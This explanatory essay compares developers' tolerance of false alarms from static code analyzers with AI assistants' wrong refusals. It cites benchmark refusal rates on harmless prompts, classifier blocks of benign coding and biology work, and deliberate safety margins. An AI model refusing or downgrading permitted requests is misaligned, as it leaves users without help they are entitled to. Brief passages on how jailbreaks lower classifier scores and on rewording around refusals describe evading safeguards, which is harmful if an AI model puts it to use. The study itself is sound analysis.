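# What false-positive tolerance in code analysis tools predicts about over-refusal in AI assistants

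## Code analyzers, refusals and the two kinds of error

Static analyzers are programs that inspect source code without running it and report possible faults. Software companies have used them for decades, and researchers have studied what developers do when the reports are wrong. AI assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT make a similar error. The companies behind them try to stop requests that could help someone attack a computer network or build a weapon, but they also stop some harmless ones. Over-refusal means refusing, blocking or downgrading harmless requests, and a single case is a wrong refusal. Far more is known about how developers react to wrong warnings than about how users react to wrong refusals, so the research on developers may help predict how users react.

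### What an analyzer reports

An analyzer looks for patterns that lead to trouble. Engineers at Google give as examples calculations that overflow, tests that never run and logging statements that would crash the program. Pylint's *possibly-used-before-assignment / E0606*, a page in the manual of an analyzer for the Python language, contains a function much like this one:

```python
def check_lunchbox(items):
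    if not items:
        empty = True
    print(empty)
```

The variable `empty` gets a value only when the lunchbox has nothing in it. If the lunchbox holds a sandwich, the program crashes on the last line because `empty` has no value to print. Pylint correctly warns that the variable may have no value there, and the developer can fix the bug by adding `empty = False` at the top.

A second function follows an example in Clang's *FAQ and How to Deal with Common False Positives*, which belongs to an analyzer for C and related languages:

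```python
def cost_per_guest(total, guests):
    count = 0
    for guest in guests:
        count += 1
    return total / count
```

With an empty guest list, the loop never runs, `count` stays at zero and the division fails. An analyzer that follows this path will report a possible division by zero. But if the rest of the program calls the function only after at least one guest has booked, the fault can never happen and the warning is a false alarm. The five lines alone don't show whether the list can be empty. Clang's advice is to add a line asserting that the length is above zero, which gives the analyzer the missing fact.

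Analyzers commonly raise false alarms because they treat more paths through a program as possible than can really occur, as Du, Feng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, a study of an analyzer at the Chinese technology company Tencent. Analyzers do this to miss fewer faults, but as a result they warn about paths that no running program will take.

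Requests to an assistant often have the same gap. Fortune (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which Astra, an OpenAI model, refuses to help a person find and patch a security flaw because the request resembles preparation for an attack. A defender and an attacker could type the same sentence, and it may not include who is asking or why, which is the information that distinguishes them.

### Three ways to turn a request down

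The model itself may decline, because its training has made refusal the likely response to certain requests. The user then receives an ordinary written reply that gives only some of the help requested, or none.

A safety classifier, a separate and smaller AI system that checks requests or answers, may also block the request. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a version built at Anthropic that checks the answer while the model is writing it, so it can block the answer partway through.

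In a fallback, a less capable model answers the flagged request instead of the model the user chose. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with a fallback in June 2026. When classifiers flag a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it and the user sees a notice. Anthropic argues that this is a far better experience than an outright refusal. A fallback on a harmless request still counts as over-refusal, since the user gets a weaker answer.

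Companies combine these methods. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes layers of trained refusals and classifiers around a single model. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, some cybersecurity requests to Opus 5 are passed to another model, while attempts to extract its internal reasoning are blocked. Anthropic's classifiers also check files, search results and everything else the model reads, so text the user never typed can cause a switch.

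Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* explains that a classifier block on its developer platform carries a special code, while a refusal the model writes itself arrives as normal text. A company can therefore count the blocks automatically, but a person or program has to read the replies to find the model's own refusals. The code does not show whether a block was justified. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists five categories of classifier refusal and notes that benign or beneficial work can also trigger the checks for four of them.

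### Four outcomes, three rates

A code analyzer's warning and an assistant's refusal both result from a yes/no check, which has four possible outcomes. A true positive is a fault that the analyzer flags or a harmful request that the assistant refuses. A false positive is a warning about sound code or a refusal of a harmless request. A false negative is a fault that the analyzer misses or a harmful request that the assistant doesn't refuse, and a true negative is sound code that isn't flagged or a harmless request that isn't refused.

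Suppose an analyzer checks 1,000 functions, 50 of which contain a fault. The numbers are invented.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 40 (true positives) | 10 (false negatives) | 50 |
| Sound | 95 (false positives) | 855 (true negatives) | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all cases that are faulty (50 of 1,000, or 5%). The false-positive rate is the share of sound cases that the analyzer flags (95 of 950, or 10%). The false discovery rate is the share of all warnings that are wrong (95 of 135, or about 70%). Recall is the share of faulty cases that the analyzer catches (40 of 50, or 80%).

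So the same tool on the same code is wrong 10% or 70% of the time, depending on the denominator. The tool's designer may well look at the 10% figure, but a developer reading the list of warnings will find that 70% of them are false.

The base rate links the two. Writing f for the false-positive rate, r for recall and b for the base rate, the false discovery rate is

f(1 − b) / [f(1 − b) + rb].

If half of the 1,000 functions were faulty and the analyzer performed as before, it would flag 400 faulty functions and 50 sound ones, so 11% of its warnings would be wrong. That share would be lower only because there were more faults to find. *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial text-safety filter, likewise points out that a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless texts reveals little about what share of an AI safeguard's flags will be wrong in use, where harmful texts are rare.

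The literature does not keep these terms apart. At Tencent, Du and colleagues examined 433 alarms, found that 328 were false, and called the resulting 76% a false positive rate. Because it is a share of alarms, it is actually a false discovery rate. Calculating the false positive rate would also require a count of the sound code that raised no alarm. They estimated that the true share of false alarms was probably above 90%, because they had to discard many records of false alarms that lacked enough context. Developers needed 10 to 20 minutes to examine each alarm. With about three false alarms for every real bug, they spent 30 to 60 minutes checking false alarms per bug found.

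AI companies often publish another figure, the share of all traffic that a safeguard stops. Anthropic put it at under 5% of sessions for Fable 5 at launch. Cunningham and colleagues report 0.05% of live traffic for their classifier system, against 0.38% for its predecessor. In the table above, the equivalent is 135 of 1,000. When harmful requests are rare, this figure gives a rough upper limit on the false-positive rate. It doesn't determine the false discovery rate, because the 0.05% could be almost entirely attacks or almost entirely harmless requests, such as chemistry homework.

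### Moving the threshold

Many classifiers produce a score, and the operator picks a threshold above which the check acts. Suppose the analyzer in the table works this way. Raising the threshold might cut the false alarms from 95 to 19, but it would also reduce the number of faults caught from 40 of the 50 to perhaps 30. Lowering it might raise the number caught to 47, but with 285 false alarms. The right threshold depends on how bad a missed fault is compared with a false alarm.

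Some analyzers have no visible setting for the balance between false alarms and missed bugs, so their rules determine it. Pylint gives no warning when a program runs the same test before setting a variable and before using it. Code in between could change the result of the test, so Pylint misses some errors, according to its manual. Tencent's analyzer, by contrast, raises many false alarms, which Du and colleagues attribute to a decision to put catching every bug ahead of precision.

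Operators of AI safeguards can start by deciding how many false flags they will tolerate. Cunningham and colleagues set one classifier's threshold so that it would flag 0.1% of a public collection of chats. *Iris Content Guard* (2026), which presents a model for reviewing conversations, compared models with each allowed to flag at most 5% of safe items. Its own model, Iris, caught 78.6% of harmful requests, while a DeepSeek model with almost the same F1 score, a standard measure that combines precision and recall, caught only 46.6%. The models differ in how well their scores separate harmful items from safe ones that look suspicious. When scores bunch near 0 and 1, a threshold high enough to spare the safe items also misses many of the harmful ones.

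A better classifier can reduce both kinds of error at once, and so can a second check. Cunningham and colleagues run a lightweight classifier over all traffic and send roughly the most suspicious tenth to a more accurate one. The first classifier can produce many false positives because its flags trigger a closer look rather than a refusal.

Any given classifier still trades missed harmful requests against wrong refusals, though, and companies with dangerous models have mostly chosen to accept more wrong refusals. The launch version of Anthropic's developer guide to Fable 5 describes the safeguards as tuned first for robustness, so benign technical work sometimes sets them off. When Anthropic later redeployed the model with a new classifier, it acknowledged that the classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5%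 of requests in a set of tests that try to get round its cybersecurity safeguards, up from 59% for an earlier model. That figure measures recall, not how often Astra refuses harmless requests. OpenAI also expected more friction at launch than it ultimately wants.

OpenAI also applies a stricter threshold to accounts it assesses as higher risk. This can make sense if harmful requests are actually more common in that group, because there are then fewer wrong refusals for each harmful request stopped.

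### What the developer evidence predicts

Five predictions for refusals follow from experience with analyzers. Some rest on firmer ground than others.

1. Users react to the share of alarms that are wrong. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* stresses that developers act on the error rate they perceive, and counts as an "effective false positive" any warning after which they took no positive action. If this carries over, a user who meets ten refusals and finds nine of them mistaken will think badly of the check, however many harmless requests it let pass. There is room for doubt. A developer reads a list that contains nothing but warnings, while the user of an assistant also sees every answer that arrived without trouble.

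2. People tolerate hard stops less than warnings. Google lets a check halt the building of a program only if it produces no effective false positives, but accepts up to 10% for comments that appear while colleagues review the code. By the same logic an outright block should need to be more accurate than a fallback, which at least leaves the user with an answer.

3. Distrust spreads from wrong alarms to right ones. In 2011 Google discontinued an early attempt to show warnings from FindBugs, an analyzer for the Java language, during code review, in part because false positives had cost the tool its users' confidence. Once developers lose faith, they ignore the accurate results along with the rest. A user with several wrong refusals behind them would likewise take a justified one for another mistake.

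4. People work around a check before they leave it. Developers can use suppression, which means telling the analyzer, by a comment in the code or a setting, to stop reporting a given warning. Reid (2020), in *False positives over time*, summarizes a short 2005 paper by Andy Chou, a co-founder of the analyzer company Coverity, whose list of responses runs from annotations and overrides to giving up the tool. Chou also observed that false alarms pile up, because developers fix the real defects and leave the false ones in place. Assistants have a faint echo of this: a flagged message that stays in a conversation can trigger the same safeguard again, and Anthropic suggests editing it before a retry. Rewording of that kind is the obvious workaround for a refusal.

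5. People leave when an alternative is cheap. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) names false positives as a main reason why developers ignore or abandon analyzers. Yet at Tencent, where the analyzer scans every change and review of its alarms is part of the job, developers went on examining them with three in four or more false. A high error rate may not be enough to drive people away if they have nowhere to go. Users of assistants often do, including open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run without the original company's controls.

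The main weakness of the comparison is that a correct warning helps the developer by pointing to a fault in their own code, while a correct refusal usually protects someone else and seldom helps the user who is refused. Refused users might therefore feel little loyalty even to an assistant that never refused wrongly.

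## How many false alarms developers accept

Google allows up to 10% of an analyzer's warnings to be wrong, the analyzer company Coverity aimed for less than 20%, and two researchers at Microsoft recommended no more than 15 to 20%. All three limits are false discovery rates, although software engineers usually call them false-positive rates. The evidence behind the limits varies a lot, and they define "wrong" in very different ways.

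### When a warning counts as wrong

*Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* counts a warning as an "effective false positive" if the developer takes no positive action after seeing it, whether or not the fault is real. A correct warning that the developer ignores therefore counts as a false positive, while a wrong one that still leads the developer to improve the code does not.

A wrong warning doesn't count if it still leads to an improvement. Google gives an example from Java, where a hash table stores values under keys, much as a phone book stores numbers under names:

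```java
if (phoneBook.contains("555-0142")) {
```

Java's `contains` method searches the values in a hash table, but many programmers use it when they mean to search the keys. Google's analyzer therefore warns that the programmer probably wanted `containsKey`. If the programmer did want to search the values, the warning is wrong, but the programmer may still switch to `containsValue`, which does the same thing as `contains` and is easier to read. In that case, Google doesn't count the warning as an effective false positive.

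A correct warning counts as false if the developer doesn't understand it and so does nothing. One of Google's checks flagged calls that passed too many arguments to a text-formatting function. About once a week, a developer complained that the check had miscounted. The check was right every time, because the function accepts only the placeholder `%s` and the developer had used another. The complaints ended when the team explained this in the message. Google says developers react the same way to warnings that are correct but unimportant.

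*Tricorder* (Sadowski, van Gogh and colleagues, 2015), a paper on Google's analysis platform, describes how researchers and developers can differ on what counts as a false positive. Some checks rely on notes in the code, such as which lock protects a variable, and may report a problem in sound code if a note is missing. Researchers usually don't call this a false positive, because they expect the developer to supply the note, but some developers do, because there was no bug.

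### Google's 10 percent

*Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* says in a footnote that its first author, Caitlin Sadowski, initially chose the 10% limit for code review "somewhat arbitrarily", and that 10% seems to suit developers and matches the cutoff at other companies. In the earlier paper, Sadowski and colleagues had named Coverity as one of those companies and cited its 2012 report on software quality. But Coverity's engineers said in 2010 that they aimed for below 20%, so the companies agree less closely than the footnote suggests.

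Before a new analyzer goes live at Google, its team checks it against the limit by running it over existing code and judging a sample of the warnings by hand. Developers should feel that at least 90% of the warnings point to a real issue. Once the analyzer is live, Google keeps checking by comparing how often developers click to mark a warning useless with how often they click to request or apply a fix. In 2014, the share of these clicks that marked a warning useless was typically around 5% across all analyzers, and Google later reported an overall effective false-positive rate just below 5%.

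The click data record real behaviour, but they don't quite measure effective false positives, which are warnings that developers see and don't act on. On an average day the platform produced 93,000 findings, and developers clicked to request a fix for 716 and to complain about 48, which together make up less than 1%. Most of the others concerned lines that the developer hadn't changed, so the review didn't display them, and Google couldn't count how many warnings developers saw. The clicks miss developers who read a warning and silently ignore it, which makes the measured rate too low. They also miss developers who fix a problem before the reviewer sees it, which makes the rate too high. The true share of warnings that developers see and don't act on could be well above 5%.

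### Coverity's 20 and 30 percent

Coverity sells a code analyzer that grew out of research at Stanford. *A couple billion lines of code later*, a talk by Chou, Chelf and colleagues about turning that research into a product, reports more than 400 customers. In 2010 the company's engineers wrote that false alarms easily cause trouble once they exceed 30% of reports, because people ignore the tool and real bugs get lost among the false ones. They aimed for less than 20% in their mature checks, and typically chose to reduce false alarms over finding more bugs when they couldn't do both.

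Both numbers came from experience with customers rather than from a study. The engineers also thought a single rate was too simple a measure. Some false alarms are so silly that they make the tool look stupid, and the first few reports matter far more than later ones. If roughly the first three are all false, people tend to dismiss the tool.

The risk that a new user's first three reports are all false rises quickly with the false-positive rate. If each report is false with probability d, independently of the others, the risk is d³. That is one in 125 at a rate of 20% and about one in 37 at 30%. Du and colleagues found a rate of 76% among the alarms they examined at Tencent, which would make the risk 44%. The real risk is probably higher at each rate, since an analyzer that mishandles one pattern will produce the same false alarm wherever the pattern recurs.

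### What developers say they would tolerate

For *What Developers Want and Need from Program Analysis*, Christakis and Bird (2016) invited 2,000 randomly chosen Microsoft developers to take a survey, and 375 responded. They asked for the largest false positive rate each developer would tolerate, as a percentage of the analyzer's results. 90% of respondents would accept a rate of 5%, 47% would accept 15%, and 24% would accept 20%.

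Christakis and Bird advise designers to aim for a false-alarm rate no higher than 15 to 20%, but their survey results support a stricter limit. A 15% rate would be unacceptable to 53% of respondents, and a 20% rate to 76%. To be acceptable to most of them, an analyzer has to stay below 15%.

Developers' answers also depended on the question. When Christakis and Bird made them choose, 49.3% wanted fewer false alarms even if the tool missed some real bugs, and 50.7% wanted more real bugs found even if that meant more false alarms. But when developers ranked what annoyed them about analyzers, false positives came third, after unwanted checks that are on by default and badly written messages, while missed bugs came second from last. Missed bugs may have ranked lower because developers see every false alarm but rarely learn which bugs the analyzer missed.

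The survey gives little support to the idea that false alarms make developers stop using analyzers. Only 9% of respondents, or about 34 people, had used analyzers and stopped. The most common reasons were that their team no longer required one (24%), they couldn't find one that fit their needs (21%), and they had moved to a team or company that didn't use one (18%). Christakis and Bird still conclude that high false positive rates lead to disuse, based on the ranking of annoyances and one developer's comment that many people ignored the team's analyzer because of its false positives. But developers can ignore a tool for years without giving it up if their employer keeps it running.

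An older and much smaller study explains some of the annoyance. In *Why Don't Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?*, Johnson, Song and colleagues (2013) interviewed 16 professional developers at a large company and four graduate students with industry experience for 40 to 60 minutes each. Their questions included what makes a good analyzer and whether the person had ever consciously avoided using one. They also watched most of the participants work with a tool.

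Fourteen of the 20 participants complained about the tools' output. This category covered long, badly organized lists of warnings as well as false positives, though later writers sometimes treat it as a count of people who objected to false positives. One participant, faced with such a list, called it "a bunch of junk to sift through". Nineteen said that tools failed to explain what was wrong, why it mattered or what to do about it. Some thought they would mind false positives less if the tool presented its results better. Johnson and colleagues didn't ask participants what rate of false positives they would tolerate. All the participants had used analyzers, so the study can't show why other developers never start using them.

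### Counting fixes

Facebook and Amazon mostly measure the fix rate, the share of reported problems that developers resolve, instead of judging which warnings are false. Fixes are much easier to count than false positives. In *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (2019), Distefano, Fähndrich and colleagues explain that to know the true false-positive rate, people would have to judge every report while thousands of changes a day alter the code.

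Facebook's experience with Infer, an analyzer for its mobile apps and servers, shows that a low rate of false alarms may not be enough to get warnings fixed. At first Infer checked the whole Android app every night, and its team assigned 20 to 30 of the issues it found to the developers who seemed best able to fix them. Developers fixed almost none of them, though the team believed that fewer than 20% of Infer's reports were false, which would have met Coverity's target. The team then posted the warnings as comments on new changes during code review. The fix rate rose to over 70%, although the analysis and its rate of false alarms stayed the same. By Google's definition, nearly every warning was an effective false positive before the switch and fewer than 30% were afterwards.

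Developers explained that a report about old code forced them to stop what they were doing and recall something else, and that it often had little to do with their current work. A comment on a change they had just written avoided both problems. TechBeacon reports that Facebook aimed for fix rates of 70 to 80%.

Developers can value a check even when its fix rate is lower. The rate was only about 50% for Infer's reports on concurrency errors, which occur when parts of a program running at the same time interfere with each other. Developers still said they valued these reports, because such errors are hard to track down by other means.

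Luo, Mukherjee and colleagues, in *Long-term Static Analysis Rule Quality Monitoring Using True Negatives*, found further problems with the fix rate as a measure at Amazon. Developers readily remove a password written into the code, because it is easy to remove and there is almost never a good reason to keep it. They are slower to replace a weak encryption method, because other programs may rely on it and would stop working. A low fix rate can therefore mean that the repair is hard or has to wait, even if everyone agrees that the warning is right.

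The fix rate can also fall because a rule works, since developers who agree with the rule stop triggering it and the warnings increasingly go to those who don't. One of Amazon's rules warns developers who open files in a certain way and forget to close them. Of the 246 developers who received this warning, 142 (58%) fixed the problem before their change was merged. Of the 62 who later wrote the same kind of code again, 48 got it right without a warning. The other 14 got the warning again, and only four of them fixed the problem. Counting only the second round, the fix rate is 29% and the rule looks poor, although most of the returning developers had apparently learned from it.

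Luo and colleagues studied five rules, and all five soon settled at a fix rate of around 20%, but the rules were not equally good. Among developers with at least three relevant changes, 19% mostly failed to fix or avoid the problem that the file rule detects, compared with 81% for a rule about cloud storage. Few developers wrote the same kind of code several times, and Luo and colleagues warn that they didn't intend any of their results to be statistically significant.

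### How strong the evidence is

The published figures count different things, and only some of them record what developers did.

| Figure | Where it comes from | What it counts | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 10% | *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* | Warnings that led to no positive action | Rule of thumb that Google later enforced |
| About 5% | Sadowski and colleagues | Complaints as a share of clicks on warnings | Measured behaviour |
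| Below 20%, trouble above 30% | Coverity's engineers | Reports that are false | Rules of thumb from experience with customers |
| 15%, acceptable to 47% | Christakis and Bird | Largest share of false results a developer would tolerate | Stated preference |
| Over 70% | Distefano and colleagues | Issues that developers fixed when told during code review | Measured behaviour |
| 58%, for one rule | Luo and colleagues | Developers who fixed the problem at the first warning | Measured behaviour |

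None of these studies varied the rate of false alarms experimentally. That would mean giving similar developers the same tool with, say, 5%, 20% and 40% false alarms, and recording when they stopped reading the warnings. Umann and Porkoláb (2025), in *Why do or why don't software developers use static analysis tools?*, reviewed six studies published since 2010 with at least 20 participants each. All six relied on surveys or interviews, though one also examined the settings of 176 open-source projects, and none appears to have varied the rate. Facebook's move to code review comes closest to an experiment, but it changed when developers saw the warnings, not the share that were false.

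Several of the figures also share a source, Coverity. Sadowski and colleagues cite it in support of 10%, Christakis and Bird cite it in support of 20%, and Luo and colleagues cite its own figure of 30%. Much of the apparent consensus therefore comes from one company's impression of its customers. There is decent evidence that developers dislike false alarms and that many say they want fewer than one in six or seven, but only weak evidence for any particular rate at which they give up on a tool.

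### Why tolerance depends on the task

A simple calculation explains why one limit can't suit every task. Let d be the share of warnings that are false, c the cost of checking one warning and B the benefit of catching a real bug. On average, a warning is worth checking if (1 − d)B is greater than c. The share of false alarms therefore has to stay below

1 − c/B.

Developers at Tencent spent 10 to 20 minutes on each alarm. If each alarm takes 15 minutes to check and catching a bug saves 20 minutes of later work, checking alarms saves time overall only when fewer than 25% are false. If catching a bug saves an hour, the limit rises to 75%, and for a security hole that would take 100 hours to clean up, it rises to 99.75%. This calculation leaves out the interruption itself and the damage to trust, which may be why developers ask for false-alarm rates much lower than these limits.

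B also has to be a benefit to the person who reads the warning. Christakis and Bird examined 256 serious incidents in Microsoft's online services and classed 65% of them as reliability errors. Yet developers in their survey ranked reliability only ninth among the 13 kinds of problem they wanted analyzers to find. At meetings about the incidents, Christakis and Bird heard the comment "if developers don't feel pain, they often don't care". Refusals by AI assistants are an extreme case because even a correct one seldom helps the user who receives it. B is therefore close to zero, and the formula allows almost no wrong refusals. This is a reason to doubt that users of assistants would accept a limit of 10 or 20%, even if developers did.

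People whose job is to find security holes accept more false alarms. Facebook's security analyzer, Zoncolan, follows data from untrusted sources to sensitive parts of the company's code. Distefano and colleagues say that Facebook tolerates more false positives for problems of this kind. Security engineers can see every alarm on a dashboard, where they filter and sort them. Only about a third of Zoncolan's categories run on new changes. A security engineer on call reviews alarms about those changes and passes on the valid ones. Zoncolan comments directly to ordinary developers only on types of problem where it is very rarely wrong.

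People acted on roughly 80% of Zoncolan's reports. This figure isn't comparable to Infer's 70%, because opening a task for another team already counts as action when a security engineer reviews existing code.

Google's engineers make a similar exception in *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google*. They chose simple checks with few false alarms, but they note that the trade-offs may be very different for people who write device drivers or software for aircraft or medical devices. Specialist teams at Google also review some security and privacy results that need an expert to judge whether the problem is real.

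There is some survey evidence that users of security tools think differently. Umann and Porkoláb describe a 2024 survey of 175 such users about their tool settings. Those who had changed the settings had more often switched checks on than off, which suggests that they worried more about missed vulnerabilities than about false alarms. But 54% hadn't configured their tools at all, and a person can switch on a check without expecting it to be wrong often. At Microsoft, 40% of respondents named security as a top concern, and Christakis and Bird reported no difference between them and their colleagues in the false-alarm rate they would tolerate. Caring about security may not make someone more patient with false alarms if checking them isn't part of the job.

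### The Linux kernel dispute over an AI reviewer

Since 2026 these old figures have come up in an argument about code review by large language models. In March 2026 Roman Gushchin announced Sashiko, which uses a large language model to review every patch, or proposed change, sent to the Linux kernel's main mailing list. LWN's *The Sashiko patch-review system* (2026) reports that Gushchin tested it on 1,000 recent bugs that developers had since fixed. Sashiko caught 53% of them, and human reviewers had missed them all.

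That figure is recall, so it doesn't show how many of Sashiko's other comments were wrong. In *Re: Introduce Sashiko* (2026), a mailing list reply, a developer called the tool premature for the kernel's memory management code and wanted the false positive rate to come down "a fair bit" first. Andrew Morton wanted to make its reviews a mandatory step there. Lorenzo Stoakes and others objected that the tool was too noisy and would add work for maintainers, the already overloaded developers who look after parts of the kernel.

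The two sides also disagreed about what to count. According to *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (2026), a blog post by a Microsoft employee who works on Linux, Morton pointed out that about 60% of the reviews identified real bugs. Stoakes replied that this was a rate per review, and that the rate per comment must be worse. Suppose, as a made-up example, that Sashiko writes ten reviews with three comments each, and six of the reviews contain at least one correct comment. If all three comments in each of those six reviews are correct, 12 of the 30 comments are wrong, or 40%. If only one comment in each is correct, 24 are wrong, or 80%. Both figures are above the 30% at which Coverity expected trouble.

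Some developers were still satisfied. mirabilos (2026), in *Everyone insane or what?*, mocked the idea that a 20% false positive rate could be acceptable, in a discussion on LWN, a news site for Linux developers. Another developer, pbonzini, replied that most of the people they had talked to did accept that rate. Sashiko had found six things worth changing in one of pbonzini's patch sets, including a few small bugs. Checking its comments took about as much effort as answering a human reviewer, whose questions are also often unfounded.

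A third participant, pm215, objected that a human reviewer learns something from the answer, while a false alarm from a tool only wastes time, and cited Coverity's limits of 20 and 30%. pbonzini thought those limits applied to a different kind of tool, and that developers could tolerate more false alarms from Sashiko because it can look up related code and make sense of variable names. pm215 thought a false report took the same work whatever the tool, because someone has to read it, work out why it is wrong and dismiss it.

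pm215 was talking about c in the formula above, and pbonzini about B. A tool that finds bugs human reviewers have missed can be worth using even at a false-alarm rate that would be unacceptable in an ordinary analyzer. But the burden of a false alarm also depends on who has to deal with it. In *Neat*, another LWN comment, calvinowens (2026) said that rejecting Sashiko's false positives was often productive, but granted that somebody under time pressure could see it as purely negative. A patch's author may be glad of a second opinion, but a maintainer who has to deal with comments on hundreds of other people's patches gets less out of each one.

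The dispute also showed a weakness in judging warnings by how developers respond. One participant in the LWN discussion argued that even Sashiko's mistaken comments tend to point to tricky code that deserves an explanatory note, in which case Google wouldn't count them as effective false positives. But iabervon (2026), in *False positive identification rate*, pointed out that a reviewer that catches half of all bugs makes the code worse if its other comments lead developers to add twice as many. Google's engineers know this risk from ordinary analyzers. When a tool reports that part of a program never runs, a developer may "fix" this by adding a call to it, which would count as a successful fix even though it causes untested code to run.

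## How wrong refusals are counted, and what a 10 percent limit would require

At Google, developers' actions determine whether a warning counts as false. It is less obvious who should decide whether a refusal is wrong. Researchers who build tests label each request as harmless or harmful before they send it to a model. The company that runs an assistant counts a refusal as wrong only if the company didn't intend to block that kind of request, while users count every refusal they didn't want.

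These ways of counting can give different results for the same refusal. Suppose a consultant hired to test a hospital's network asks an assistant for code that exploits a flaw in it. The consultant will call a refusal wrong. The company that runs the assistant may call it right, because it can't check who is asking and blocks such code for everyone. A researcher might label the request harmful unless it mentions the contract.

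### Requests that only look harmful

Researchers measure over-refusal with collections of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", which asks how to stop a program. XSTest, an early benchmark from 2023, has 250 such prompts, written by hand and checked by experts. It also has 200 unsafe prompts, so a model can't do well just by answering everything. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* now lists the benchmark as saturated, which generally means that models' scores are too high to distinguish one model from another.

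The much harder OR-Bench followed in 2024 with about 80,000 prompts. In *Please refuse to answer me!*, Qi, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested three small open-weight models on the harmless prompts from both benchmarks and a third, OKTest.

| Model | Refused on XSTest | Refused on OKTest | Refused on OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4.0% | 9.7% | 30.6% |
| Llama3-8B | 5.2% | 25.3% | 67.2% |
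| Gemma2-9B | 17.6% | 27.3% | 78.7% |

Every prompt is harmless, so all of these are false-positive rates, but Qwen's is nearly eight times as high on OR-Bench as on XSTest. Qwen and Llama refuse about equally often on XSTest, yet Llama refuses more than twice as often as Qwen on OR-Bench. The figures depend at least as much on the choice of prompts as on the model.

Measuring wrong refusals also requires deciding which replies are refusals. The version of the test in Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench* searches for typical refusal phrases. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) similarly counts replies that begin with phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". This method is quick, but it also counts replies that a sentence cannot be judged without more context, which may be a fair answer.

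Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues asked 16 open-weight models to do three kinds of classification tasks while answering as people of various races, religions, genders and disabilities. On average, the models refused 1.4% of the time when judging whether one sentence followed from another, 5.6% when rating politeness and 14.7% when rating offensiveness. Refusal rates for offensiveness ranged from 0% for some models to 87% for Llama2-13B. Newer Llama and Qwen models refused far less than older ones, but newer Gemma models refused more.

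Wrong refusals gather around sensitive subjects because training a model to refuse harmful requests can also make it refuse harmless ones that resemble them. Lu and colleagues trained three small models on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. Two of the models learned to refuse more than 90% of harmful requests, but the training also pushed refusals of harmless look-alikes above 20%. Both rates rose because the models represented the two kinds of request in similar ways. Benchmarks of look-alikes therefore test a model where it is weakest, and they produce much higher rates of wrong refusal than ordinary requests do.

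The newest major benchmark is the Safety Index, which Artificial Analysis introduced in *Toward a safer future* on December 1, 2026. It combines five tests, including a version of OR-Bench. It covers only harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use, and it pairs harmful requests with harmless ones about the same kind of harm. This makes the labels more reliable, but it leaves out hard cases like the consultant's request, where people disagree about what the assistant should do.

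The index is a weighted average of the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and the share of harmless requests that it answers, with more weight on the first. Two models with the same score can therefore differ considerably in how often they refuse harmless requests. Artificial Analysis tests commercial models through their makers' own services but runs open-weight models without a safety classifier. This reflects what a determined attacker would face, but a company that adds its own classifier to an open-weight model may get more wrong refusals than Artificial Analysis measured.

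### What the operator meant to block

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 defines false positives as "uses the classifier is not intended to block". Applying this definition requires knowing what Anthropic intends. For cybersecurity, Anthropic has published a list that divides requests into four categories. A "dual use" request could serve either an attacker or a defender.

| Category | Examples | What Anthropic intended for Fable 5 |
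|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, phishing that delivers malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Authorized break-in tests, code that exploits a flaw, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block until Anthropic can limit access to people it trusts |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find, testing encryption protocols | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
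| Benign use | Debugging, writing secure code, installing patches, analyzing malware, security courses | Allow |

The consultant's request is high-risk dual use. Anthropic acknowledges that security professionals routinely do such work, and that only the context separates it from a crime. Anthropic blocks the request anyway, so by its own definition this refusal is not a false positive.

Anthropic blocks many low-risk requests on purpose so that fewer harmful ones get through. It calls this band of probably harmless requests a safety margin. Suppose a classifier scores each request from 0 to 100, and a perfect classifier would give every dangerous request at least 70. A real classifier might mistakenly give a dangerous request 55. An operator that blocks everything above 50 catches that request, but also blocks the harmless requests that score between 50 and 70.

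The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request to get it past the safeguards. Suppose a jailbreak lowers every score by 15 points. A dangerous request that would have scored 85 now scores 70, and the classifier still blocks it. A request that would have scored 60 now scores 45 and gets through, but it was probably harmless. Anthropic argues that the jailbreaks reported for Fable 5 by the end of June 2026 were of this minor kind. The company had made the margin much larger than for any earlier model, knowing that harmless requests would fall inside it more often.

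Anthropic is inconsistent about whether a block inside the margin is a false positive. When it explained the margin in June, it called these blocks false positives even though it makes them deliberately. A literal reading of the system card's definition would exclude them, because the classifier is doing what Anthropic wants.

The same confusion is greater in biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company deliberately blocked almost all biology requests when it launched the model, and expected many false positives as a result. But it also defines a false positive as a block on content outside the classifier's scope. If the scope is nearly all of biology, almost no blocked biology question counts as a false positive under that definition.

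An operator can thus reduce its false-positive count by declaring a wider scope, without answering any more requests. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* lists biology among the areas where the company's false-positive rates were lowest in September 2026. Yet the same page advises professional biologists and drug developers not to rely on Fable, because it passes a large fraction of requests about virology, toxicology and drug design to another model.

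### Refusals that users did not want

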